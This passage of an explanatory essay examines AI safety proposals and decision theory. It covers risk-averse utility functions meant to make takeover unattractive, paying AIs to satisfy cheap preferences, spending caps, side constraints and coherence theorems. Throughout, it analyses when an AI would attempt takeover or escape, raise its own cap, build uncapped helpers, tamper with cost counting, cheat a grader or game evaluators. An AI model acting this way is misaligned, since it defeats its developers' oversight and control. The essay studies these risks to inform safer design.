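The size of the prize no longer matters, and the AI's choice depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than q. The proposal's main limit is that an AI nearly certain of success will rebel whatever its developers offer, because they can't make payment any more certain than that. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems and use their work to align later ones. Those weaker systems would have to worry that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test or that someone was watching.

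A larger coefficient would make takeover even less attractive, but it could also lead the AI to steal small amounts. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. With a coefficient of 0.01, the theft is worth 0.094 and cooperation 0.500, so it cooperates. Above roughly 0.072, it would steal the $10, because the first few dollars would be worth almost as much to it as $394. There is more room to lower the coefficient. At 0.000001, the AI is nearly indifferent to risk in gambles of around $1,000, and keeping it from attempting a takeover costs about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superhuman work.

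"Acquisitive" can mean wanting more resources or being willing to take risks to get them, and this agent is acquisitive only in the first sense. Its V slopes upward everywhere, so it will always take free money. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer, if anyone knew how to train one. But once this agent has $800, all the wealth in the universe could add only 0.0003 to its utility, so it will risk almost nothing to get more.

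### Whether such preferences would survive reflection

A CARA agent can prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill say that the usual arguments give a clever AI no reason to abandon this preference, even though it seems foolish. The agent maximizes expected utility, so it meets all four conditions for coherence, and the usual money pumps don't work on it.

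Arguments from repetition don't work on a CARA agent either. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 but accept a hundred of them, because the chance of losing money over a hundred is less than 1 in 2,000. A person who thinks this way has some reason to start accepting single tosses. A CARA agent accepts a gamble X only if the average of e^(−0.01X) is below 1, and for this coin toss it is about 1.43. For independent gambles the averages multiply, so a hundred tosses give 1.43 to the hundredth power, and the agent refuses those even more firmly. It never finds that ignoring risk would have been better by its own standard. The same reasoning applies to a hundred copies of the agent that each face one toss.

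This is a good reply to anyone who expects coherence to turn a cautious agent into a bold one, but it doesn't rule out that other things might. Real systems can only approximate the function, and Thornley and MacAskill grant that the approximation might be exploitable, though they see no reason for an AI to respond by giving up its caution. An AI might also change its preferences for reasons unrelated to exploitation, as people do.

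### Criticisms of the proposal

A CARA utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, so the agent cares enormously about disasters and might see a takeover as the best way to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill give an example in which the agent cooperates anyway. An AI wants blue paperclips, strongly wants to avoid red ones, and faces a 20 percent chance of a disaster that produces 2,000 red ones. Attempting a takeover would halve that risk to 10 percent. Cooperating leaves it at 20 percent, but in 51 percent of those cases the AI gets paid and can make 394 blue paperclips, which softens the disaster, so the chance of an unsoftened disaster is 9.8 percent. The AI cooperates because softening a disaster is worth almost as much to it as preventing one. However, 9.8 percent is only just below 10 percent, and the example assumes that a small payment would still be useful in the middle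 of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximizing welfare without constraints, because the AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of disaster.

Another worry is that cooperation is risky for the AI, because its effects on the distant future are unpredictable and a takeover would let the AI control them. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, where a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, any amount of such unpredictability raises the necessary payment only from 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18. Failed takeovers also have unpredictable effects, so the uncertainty counts against both choices.

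Wei Dai raises a harder problem in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. He argues that once an AI has some wealth, the fear of losing it restrains the AI more than the prospect of the next payment. The developer then becomes a danger, because it may take the money away through error or a change in politics. Over enough years, that danger could exceed the one-time risk of trying to escape. Thornley replies that at any moment this AI wants about $400 more and little beyond that. At $10 a day it will have the $400 in 40 days, probably before anything goes wrong, whereas an escape attempt could fail immediately. The reply is more convincing for an AI that spends its pay as it arrives than for one with savings to protect.

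Wei Dai also questions whether a utility function over outcomes would produce the intended curve over dollars. Suppose one side in a war will win everything. Resources are nearly worthless until there are enough to make victory plausible, at which point each extra unit matters a great deal. Thornley accepts that the curve would bend the wrong way in such a world, but he thinks an AI would rarely be sure that resources had no other use. The point applies to any claim about diminishing returns, because the slope of V depends on what resources can achieve as well as on what the agent wants. Another participant argues similarly that if rival AIs are about to seize power, doing nothing is also dangerous, so a cautious AI may move first. In the formula, rivals lower p, the chance that cooperation succeeds.

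Steven Byrnes worries about work that people can't check. If an AI is paid whenever humans accept its safety plan, it will write plans that please them. Thornley replies that developers should pay the basic wage whether or not they accept the plan, and add a bonus years later if the plan turns out to have been good. Another objection is that cautious AIs would deprive people of useful evidence, since a failed takeover would alarm the public more than an AI that confessed for money. Thornley replies that an AI tempted to attempt a takeover must have a real chance of succeeding. The critic still thinks a failed attempt would be better evidence, but on balance would probably prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

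Everyone in this debate agrees that much depends on training. Developers can offer a model real gambles over small sums, but they can't safely offer it control of the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be cautious when little was at stake. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a first-person description of a character with the CARA function and trained four small and medium-sized models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. Two Gemma models came close to matching copies that did have it in their prompt, while two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model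 was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, and excessive caution is what leads to the $10 theft. On questionnaires, all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more, but their stated interest in power changed only a little, so teaching a model to be careful with money evidently doesn't teach it to dislike power. All of these choices were hypothetical, and a real chance at takeover would be a very different situation.

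### Satisfying cheap preferences

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) starts from wants that an AI may already have. For example, a model might want a high score from whatever program grades its work, a want that nobody intended but that developers could easily grant. Mallen compares it to hunger, which is no threat to anyone until a person has to steal to eat. If the AI can get its high score only by cheating, the developers have turned it against them over something they could have given it.

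Developers experiment to find an outcome S, such as a score or a sum of money, that is easy to provide and that the AI values about as much as a 99 percent chance of the easily provided outcome it wants most. They then give it S after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work so that it keeps trying. If all the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving it S. This condition is close to the one in Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, but the procedure doesn't require retraining the AI to value resources differently.

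Finding out what a model wants is hard in practice. When Mallen tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for completing the task, and Mallen made the donation.

The more serious drawback is that the AI's other wants can take over once its easily satisfied ones are met. Suppose 90 percent of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10 percent is a wish for long-term power. While it lacks the scores it wants, it spends most of its effort on getting them. Once it has them all, the wish for power has almost no competition, apart from the AI's fear of losing its scores if the developers catch it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a diver who, on reaching the surface, stops thinking about oxygen and goes back to thinking about everything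 else. Mallen therefore recommends the policy mainly where developers have good evidence that the easily satisfied wants are nearly all that is wrong with the AI, and he concedes that getting this evidence is harder than finding those wants.

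## Budget caps and side constraints

Agent A never has enough widgets, but a designer can still forbid it to spend more than B units. It then maximizes U(o(p)) over all plans p with c(p) ≤ B, so the best score it can reach is again V(B). B is now a limit the designer chose, and the agent may hold far more than B units.

Economists call the gain from raising a budget cap B by one unit the cap's shadow price, V(B + 1) − V(B). The shadow price averages a third of a widget for agent A at any cap, and it is zero for agent B once the cap reaches 300.

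A capped agent A is efficient at every B because, as before, it can use what it saves to make more widgets. The tie-breaker of spending least is needed only when the saving is too small to make another widget. The cap also doesn't expose the agent to money pumps, because it changes which outcomes the agent can reach but not how the agent ranks them.

So an agent can want more without limit, waste nothing, and still use only 300 units. But a positive shadow price means the agent would gain from a looser cap.

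### Whether a capped agent would raise its own cap

Suppose agent A has plenty of resources, a spending cap of 300 units, and the option of filing a request that uses 3 units and raises the cap to 1,200. It makes 100 widgets without the request and 399 with it. If its instruction is to make as many widgets as possible within the limit in force, filing is the better plan. If its instruction is never to spend more than 300, filing leaves it with 99 widgets instead of 100. Whether filing helps depends on whether the cap, B, is a fixed number in the agent's problem or something its own actions can change.

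It could also build a helper that has no cap, much like the hard-working servant that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Say the helper costs 150 units to build and then makes 10,000 widgets from 30,000 units that it finds for itself. Whether agent A wants the helper depends on the kind of cap:

- An account cap limits what the agent spends from one account to 300 units.
- A total cap limits everything that the agent and its helpers use to make widgets, to whatever figure is in force at the time.
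- A valued cap is a total cap of 300 that the agent itself cares about keeping, so it judges every plan by that figure, including a plan to file the request.

| Design | Does it have a use for more than 300 units? | Reason to file the request? | Reason to build the helper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account cap | Yes, from any other source | Yes | Yes |
| Total cap | Only if the cap rises | Yes | No |
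| Valued cap | No | No | No |

Under the account cap, the agent has nearly all the motives of an agent with no cap, because a gift of 500 units paid into a different account is worth 166 widgets to it. The total cap removes the motive to build the helper, because the helper's 30,000 units would count toward the cap. The agent still has a motive to change the cap or tamper with whatever does the counting.

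Even the valued cap works only if the designer counts the right resources. The agent has a reason to become persuasive if the count leaves out resources that other people spend after it talks them into making widgets. But if the count includes all the widget-making in the world, a rival factory that uses 200 units leaves the agent only 100, so the agent has a reason to shut the rival down.

"Caring about keeping the cap" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent never exceeds 300 itself, or that it wants the cap to stay in place whatever anyone else does. An agent of the second kind has a reason to defend the cap, perhaps even against an owner who wants to change it.

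### Forbidding an act and minimizing it

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), drew this distinction for moral rights. An agent could aim to minimize violations of rights, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". If a mob is about to kill people and burn part of a town, and punishing an innocent person would calm it, an agent with this goal should punish the innocent person, because fewer violations would follow. An agent could instead treat rights as side constraints, choosing the act that best serves its goal G from those that don't violate constraint C. This rules out punishing the innocent person, however many violations it would prevent.

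The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a starker case, in which A can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. A would violate the constraint by killing B, but not by failing to stop W. Many people find this paradoxical, since if killing is so bad, one killing seems better than three. Nozick answers that people have separate lives and aren't resources for one another, so a gain to three of them doesn't cancel what someone does to the fourth. Whether or not this moral argument is right, an agent can follow the constraint consistently as long as its ranking of outcomes depends on who did what.

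A side constraint that covers only a capped agent's own spending gives it no reason to stop others from overspending, but it also lets the agent build a helper machine that overspends. The designer can close this gap by also forbidding the agent to build or direct anything that exceeds the cap. Telling the agent to minimize overspending by anyone would close it too, but would again give the agent a reason to interfere with rivals.

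### Penalties and constrained decision processes

A penalty lowers the value of an act to the agent but leaves the act available. If breaking a rule gains 100 and carries a penalty of 50, the agent breaks the rule for a net gain of 50. Raising the penalty to 150 stops the agent until breaking the rule would gain 200. A constraint removes the act before the agent compares gains, so no gain can outweigh it.

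Some constraints can be overridden. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a borrowed tool whose owner allows a certain use only if the gain exceeds a stated amount. If that amount is 50, the rule permits the same single acts as a penalty of 50. Nozick also declines to settle whether moral constraints hold even when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from the claim that constraints hold to some extent to the claim that they hold entirely. A designer must also choose whether to make a limit absolute, and the case for having a limit doesn't by itself show that it should be.

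In a fixed situation, the right penalty can have the same effect as a cap. Suppose r units of a resource are worth 20√r to an agent. With a cap of 100, it uses 100 units, and the shadow price (the value of slightly loosening the cap, per unit) is 1. If a penalty of 1 per unit replaces the cap, the agent still stops at 100, because any further unit would add less value than the penalty removes. Now suppose a better machine doubles the value the agent gets from any amount of the resource. The penalized agent increases its use to 400 units, while the capped agent stays at 100 and only its shadow price changes, from 1 to 2. A fixed penalty therefore fails to hold use at the intended level when resources become more useful, which is when a limit matters most.

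Engineers use both methods together in the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent with limits. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states. In each state it picks an action, receives a reward, and lands in a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost to each step and a limit d on the total:

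maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and J_r and J_c are its expected total reward and expected total cost, with later steps discounted. A common way to solve the problem is to choose the policy that maximizes

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty per unit of cost. The learning program raises λ while the policy costs more than d and lowers it when the policy costs less. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this procedure reaches the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data. Once it has settled, λ is the shadow price. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) puts it in other terms, a high λ means that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to keep that cost down.

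The cap in this model applies to average cost. A policy that spends nothing in nine runs out of ten and 3,000 units in the tenth has an expected cost of 300, so it satisfies a cap of 300. Agent A has no reason to prefer a policy that spends 300 in every run, because it makes 100 widgets on average under either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of a violation and limits that must hold in every state. It also covers action masks, which come closest to Nozick's side constraints because they remove forbidden actions from the agent's options.

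The model shows that a resource-coherent agent can keep within a limit. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy keeps within the limit, then there is a best policy among those that do, and the definition of resource coherence doesn't rule out an agent that follows it. But the model takes the cost function as given. To build a machine with a valued cap, developers would need a measure of cost that covers helpers, persuaded strangers and requests for a higher limit. They would also need to train the machine to apply that measure in new situations. A system that learned from penalized rewards may have learned only to weigh the penalty for a violation against the gain, in which case a large enough gain would lead it to exceed the cap.

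### Absolute priority and the continuity condition

Nozick notes in a footnote that one could try to turn a constraint into a goal by giving infinite negative weight to one's own violations of it. He considers this a gimmick, but it helps show where an absolute limit conflicts with expected-utility theory. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study an agent for which one outcome is infinitely bad. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of that outcome is worse than every gamble with no chance of it.

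Such an agent breaks the continuity condition. Suppose it prefers 100 widgets to 50, and 50 to a breach of its cap. Continuity requires some mixture of 100 widgets and a breach that it ranks equal to 50 widgets. But the agent prefers the 50 widgets if there is any chance of a breach, even one in a billion, and prefers the 100 if there is none, so it is never indifferent. It can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that meets those three conditions has a list of utilities instead of a single number, and compares options by the first entry, then by the second if the first entries tie, and so on.

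A trader can't force a sure loss on an agent that refuses to trade off a limit against anything else, but can charge it a great deal for very little. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes an agent that pays the same fixed sum to remove a chance of something terrible, however tiny the chance is. He calls this almost a money pump. The agent gets something it cares about for its money, and Gustafsson grants that a rule against such trades may be less compelling than the rule against sure losses. He also cites a way of ranking gambles that violates continuity but that no one can exploit for a sure loss. The coherence arguments therefore don't show that an agent must be willing to trade off its limits against other things it wants.

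The more practical objection is fanaticism. If extra checking always makes a breach slightly less likely, an agent that puts minimizing the probability of a breach above everything else will spend all 300 units on checking its accounts and make no widgets. If its cap doesn't cover resources used for checking, it will want as many of them as possible. Giving an outcome absolute priority can therefore create the motive to acquire resources that the cap was supposed to remove. A side constraint in Nozick's sense avoids this because it forbids acts of a certain kind without requiring the agent to minimize the chance of a violation.

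### Constraints when the facts are uncertain

A side constraint, however, needs a rule for acts that might violate it. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith give the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Nobody is sure whether the skier means to do it, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. A moral theory that absolutely forbids intentionally killing the innocent has to specify how sure one must be that the skier isn't innocent before shooting is permitted.

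If the constraint forbids any act that might violate it, the agent can do almost nothing, because nearly every purchase carries some risk of a billing error that breaks the cap. The alternative that Jackson and Smith call the threshold view applies the constraint only when the agent is confident enough that an act would violate it, but this allows small risks to add up. Suppose the threshold is a 1 percent chance of breaking the cap, and each job carries an independent 0.5 percent chance. Each job is permissible by itself, but after 200 jobs the chance that at least one has broken the cap is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent.

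The designer could apply the threshold to the whole plan. Two jobs together carry a risk of just under 1 percent and three carry about 1.5 percent, so the agent would have to stop after two. Whether a job is allowed then depends on what else is in the same plan, and an agent that wants more widgets has a reason to describe its work as many small plans. A penalty avoids this problem because 200 small risks incur 200 times the penalty for one. This is a good argument for penalties, but they let a large enough gain justify any amount of risk.

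### When running out ends the run

Some limits work by stopping the agent. For example, a trading program that loses its capital can't trade again. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) analyzes this case as a "survival bandit", a series of choices among gambles in which gains and losses change the agent's budget and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The budget gives the agent a preference for caution or risk, even though none is built into its goal of maximizing expected total reward.

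In the main example, an AI assistant helps a user whose accumulated satisfaction is the budget. The user leaves if satisfaction runs out. Suppose it is at 10 with one round left.

| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average change | Average the assistant experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

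The last two columns differ because the assistant can't lose more than the 10 it has. Losses of 20 and 100 both reduce its budget by 10, so it picks the extreme answer, which has the worst possible result.

With many rounds left, the same low budget makes the assistant cautious. Let F be the value of the remaining rounds if the user stays, and assume for simplicity that F doesn't depend on the reply. The extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95F and asking for more detail is worth 1 + F, so asking is better once F exceeds 160. With a budget so large that no run of bad luck could exhaust it, the assistant picks the moderate answer, which has the best true average. The proofs assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably doesn't depend on all of these assumptions.

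Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small version on language models. A player with $1 chooses each round between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. Over three rounds, starting with the gamble gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. Three reasoning models from 2025 took the gamble when prompted to think at length and the sure dollar when prompted to think briefly. Two models without reasoning took the sure dollar, as did all five when the game had ten rounds. The trials were illustrative and too few for statistics.

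The assistant's owner may have to bear the whole loss of 100. Changing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 won't help, because the assistant can lose only 10. A bonus of more than 8 for asking for more detail would make the assistant ask instead. An action mask would rule out extreme answers at any budget, but something would have to recognize such an answer before it reached the user, and the owner in this model sees only the results.

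## Whether coherence requires long-term goals

Every agent described so far cares about how things turn out, such as how many widgets it ends up with or whether it has a ticket by tonight. But utility can instead depend on whole histories, meaning complete records of what happened and what the agent did at each step. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue for a point Bales also makes, that every behavior fits some utility function and so coherence alone predicts nothing.

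### The twitching creature

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) illustrates Shah's objection with a creature that just twitches. If it twitches left, then right, then right again, it has produced one of eight possible three-twitch histories. A utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven gives the creature the highest possible score. The creature therefore counts as an expected-utility maximizer, even though it has no plan and perhaps no preferences.

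Shah argues that the twitching creature isn't trying to twitch. Its utility function is only an observer's description, chosen to match whatever the creature does. If the creature breaks down before the third twitch, a utility function that gives 1 to left-right-stop fits its behavior just as well. So its twitching is no reason to expect it to want the food and safety that would keep it in working order.

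Resource coherence becomes equally empty if outcomes are whole histories. The cost condition compares plans that have the same outcome, but plans with different actions produce different histories, so no plan can be compared with one that reaches the same outcome using fewer resources. The trading condition has the same problem. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), the researcher Steven Byrnes discusses Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent for each of a series of pizza swaps and ends up with the original pizza. This is a mistake if the customer only cares which pizza they end up eating. But if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, they have paid a few cents for something they wanted.

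Plenty of ordinary behavior is like this. In the discussion of *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* (2025), a post about what makes something a utility maximizer, one participant points out that a commuter pays to travel to work every morning and home every evening. The commuter ends each day back at home with less money, but the train company isn't running a money pump.

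Shah objects only to deriving the danger of AI from coherence alone. He doesn't claim that AI is safe, or that anyone would build a twitching robot. He notes that in a world without chance, the expected utility theorem requires little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange if those were enough to show that an AI would take over the world. Alex Turner's theorems address the separate question of whether most utility functions over histories would lead to power-seeking.

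### Values that must agree from one step to the next

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replies that almost any system maximizes some utility function, but far fewer maximize one about things far from their present actions. He begins *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) with caches, which are results that a program stores to avoid recalculating them. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. If a program's stored list has 3, 5 and 11 in a row, anyone can tell that it contains an error without looking at the rest of the list.

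An agent's values have to fit together in a similar way. In Wentworth's example, an agent holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number matters. On each turn, the agent can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or use a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move does nothing if it doesn't apply or would take the number out of range. Suppose the agent holds 23 with one turn left, so it can finish with 22, 23, 25 or 70. Compare a goal that scores a final number n as n with one that scores it as 99 − n.

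| Number | Value if high numbers are better | Value if low numbers are better |
|---|---|---|
| 23, at the end | 23 | 76 |
| 25, at the end | 25 | 74 |
| 22, at the end | 22 | 77 |
| 70, at the end | 70 | 29 |
| 23, with one turn left | 70 | 77 |

The goals call for different moves, but under both of them the value of holding 23 is the best value the agent can reach in one step. The same is true on every earlier turn. If V now stands for the value of a state S at time t, rather than the value of a budget,

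V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

This is a form of the Bellman equation. The agent's goal enters only at the final time T, where V(S, T) is the utility of ending in S. An observer can therefore check the equation at earlier steps without knowing the goal. If a program gives 23 a value of 80 but the highest-valued number it can reach from there has a value of 70, its values are wrong for every possible goal about the final number.

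The test also works on agents that don't store values. Suppose an agent's choices run in a circle, like those of the fruit trader's customer. It always switches from a cookie to a carrot, from a carrot to a pizza and from a pizza to a cookie, even though it could keep what it has. If all these choices are optimal, the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza. All three must then be worth the same, so the agent can't be pursuing a final goal that distinguishes between them.

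### The proof for three states

Wentworth turns this argument into a theorem in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In his setup, the agent always knows what state it is in and where each action leads, and only the state at time T has value. Wentworth proves that some policies aren't optimal for any goal about the final state, except the trivial goal that rates every final state equally.

Take three states, X, Y and Z, and suppose the agent can move from any of them to any other in one step. Its policy is always to stay where it is. Let u(X), u(Y) and u(Z) be the values of ending in each state, and consider the last step:

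- From X, the agent could end in Y or Z but ends in X. If that is optimal, u(X) is at least as high as u(Y) and u(Z).
- From Y, it ends in Y, so u(Y) is at least as high as u(X) and u(Z).
- From Z, it ends in Z, so u(Z) is at least as high as u(X) and u(Y).

All three conditions hold only if u(X) = u(Y) = u(Z). Other policies are compatible with more goals:

| Policy | From X, go to | From Y, go to | From Z, go to | Optimal for goals that rate |
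|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | X | Y | Z | all three equally |
| Go in a circle | Y | Z | X | all three equally |
| Leave only Z | X | Y | X | X and Y equally, and Z no higher |
| Head for X | X | X | X | X at least as high as Y and Z |

In the general proof, Wentworth looks for pairs of situations in which the agent could move to either of two states but picks a different one each time. If both choices are optimal, the two states have the same value, and so do the final states that the policy reaches from them. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for the trivial goal. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for at least one goal that distinguishes between final states.

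This proof doesn't involve a trader, so Wentworth uses it to answer people who dismiss coherence arguments because nobody will go around running money pumps. He expects the result to hold approximately for agents that are approximately optimal. But the proof fails if the agent can't see everything about its current state, and real agents usually can't.

The theorem also applies to a whole policy, not a single run. An agent that starts in X and stays there does as well as possible if its goal is to end in X. An observer can detect incoherence only by knowing that the agent would also have stayed in Y or Z. Byrnes points out a related exception. If the agent always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each final state, every route is the best way to reach its final state.

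An agent that always stays put is also resource-coherent if staying uses no resources, because it spends nothing and never makes a losing trade. It might be content with whatever it has, or it might have no preference between X and Y. An agent can therefore be resource-coherent even when no goal about the final state explains its behavior.

### Rewards along the way

Wentworth describes the assumption that only the final state counts as "load-bearing". If the agent can also get rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, which can be found by working backward from the last step.

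Suppose ending in X is worth 5, ending in Y or Z is worth nothing, and the agent has two moves. Even if staying put in Y or Z gives up that 5, an observer can treat it as optimal by assuming that the agent also gets rewards for staying. On the last move, an agent in Y or Z gains 5 by going to X, so a reward of 6 for staying is enough to keep it there. This makes Y and Z worth 6 before the last move, while X is worth only 5, so an agent in X would want to leave on the first move. On that move, a reward of 2 for staying in X prevents this, and a reward of 1 for staying in Y or Z breaks the tie between those two.

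| State | Value of ending there | Reward for staying, last move | Value before last move | Reward for staying, first move | Value before first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Staying put is now the best policy from every state, even though the agent also has a goal that favors ending in X. The method works for any policy and any number of steps, because each reward only has to outweigh what the agent could gain later by doing something else.

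An observer could also explain the twitching creature by assuming a reward for each twitch instead of a single score for the whole history, so Shah and Wentworth are both right. Wentworth says in a footnote that Shah knew his observation was misleading by itself and was using it to make a different point.

Wentworth draws an analogy to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but only some fields are possible in empty space, away from the charges. Similarly, coherence restricts an agent's behavior only away from the things its goal directly rewards.

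### Which way the implication runs

Wentworth's theorem shows that if an agent cares only about the final state, its choices at different points must be consistent with each other. It doesn't show the converse, that an agent with consistent choices cares about the final state. Suppose an agent likes being in X and gives no weight to anything after its next step. From every other state it goes to X, and once there it stays. This policy is optimal for the goal of ending in X, even though the agent never considers where it will end. To distinguish it from an agent that plans ahead, an observer would need a case where the only way to X leads through an unpleasant state, which the planner would accept but the short-sighted agent might not.

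Conversely, the theorem implies that if an agent's behavior doesn't fit any goal about the final state, whatever it is maximizing must depend mostly on what happens along the way. Wentworth also makes a conditional claim, that coherence arguments apply when long-range objectives dominate an agent's behavior. In the 2025 discussion of utility maximizers, a writer asked him whether by a "reasonable" utility function he meant one that isn't myopic and concerns some future state of the world, and he said yes. He added that he usually thinks of distance in space as well as time, but that the theorem supports only the version about time.

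Even an agent that cares only about the final state doesn't need to look far ahead, because the final time T can be soon. The ticket buyer cares only about whether it has a ticket tonight or its owner has canceled the errand, so its goal has the form the theorem requires, with a horizon of a few hours. The theorem also doesn't limit which final states an agent prefers. The goal can be to end with exactly 100 widgets or with as many as possible, so the theorem doesn't support the acquisition claim or the scope claim.

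### Caring about the result and about how to get there

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* ends by contrasting long-term planning with short-term utility maximization, which even a rock's behavior fits. In the discussion below it, Byrnes objects that the wording suggests a false dichotomy, since someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act with honor along the way.

Suppose Bob gives a value of 1 to each thousand dollars of debt he repays and −5 to telling a lie. He can repay $8,000 honestly or $10,000 by lying to a customer. The honest plan scores 8 and the lie scores 10 − 5 = 5, so he repays $8,000. If he could repay $10,000 honestly, he would. An observer who considers only Bob's final debts sees him choose $8,000 in one case and $10,000 in the other, though both amounts were possible each time. By the reasoning of the toy theorem, the two results must be equally good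 for Bob. In fact he prefers to repay more, but he also cares about not lying. His preferences satisfy all four conditions for expected utility, and by his own standard he has wasted nothing.

Byrnes proposes a similar design in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. The AI scores each plan by how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. Whether humans remain in control depends on the whole course of the plan, not just the final state. If the AI only needed humans to end up in control, it could take power now and give it back much later. Byrnes's AI can still invent things and plan for the long term. He grants that it would make fewer paperclips than an AI that cared about nothing else, and he leaves open how it would learn such concepts or apply them in unfamiliar situations. If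 it simply averages the scores, enough paperclips could also outweigh human control, as with the penalties discussed earlier.

Byrnes accepts in principle the argument that Bob's dislike of lying is really a preference about the final state, because everything he does leaves traces. Given the laws of physics, a preference for never lying corresponds to some extremely complicated preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. But no real agent could measure those traces, and in any practical description of the world there are many ways to reach the same final state. An agent that cares only about what a ledger records in 2050 can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then alter the ledger, which would gain nothing for an agent that cares about its conduct.

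Byrnes and Wentworth disagree less than this exchange suggests. Wentworth holds that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must act approximately like a utility maximizer with respect to the distant things it is trying to affect. Bob does act like one whenever honesty isn't at stake. They still disagree about how well the approximation will describe powerful AI. In the discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, a later essay by Byrnes, one participant defends the simplified picture of an agent that cares only about the future. He argues that it is a good approximation in some circumstances, such as when value adds up over time, so the future matters more than the present. He also says that nobody he knows thinks rational people can care only about the distant future. But an approximation that fits most of an agent's behavior could still miss the few cases in which it refuses to lie or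 take power, and those cases may matter most.

Byrnes returned to Shah's objection in 2026 and divided the argument for AI risk into two parts. The first has to show that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second that a highly competent agent that does will seek things like resources and survival. Coherence arguments can help only with the second. He imagines a pretend stock market in a high school class where nobody cares about ending up with lots of fake money, and everyone wants the prices to show their favorite funny numbers. There would be easy profits everywhere, and no student would be making a mistake by ignoring them. One reply is that the pranksters would soon run out of money and traders with consistent strategies would take over. This is true if the class contains such traders, but it is an argument about competition rather than coherence.

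Yudkowsky replies to Shah that if developers score an AI on later outcomes, training will penalize strategies that run in circles, and a preference for histories full of circular trades won't survive. Byrnes accepts this as a legitimate way to fill in the first part, and even thinks people should expect, by default, that powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the argument then depends on a prediction about how developers will train AI, which no coherence theorem provides. The timing of the scoring also matters. Scoring a program on whether it has a ticket tonight favors planning as far as tonight, but doesn't by itself favor caring about next year.

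## Money pumps against short-sighted agents

An agent that cares only about tonight may still be running tomorrow. If its money carries over, a trader could buy that money for almost nothing at the end of each night. Coherence may therefore push the agent toward caring about the distant future, depending on how the agent discounts the future and whose loss counts.

### Steady discounting, present bias and complete disregard

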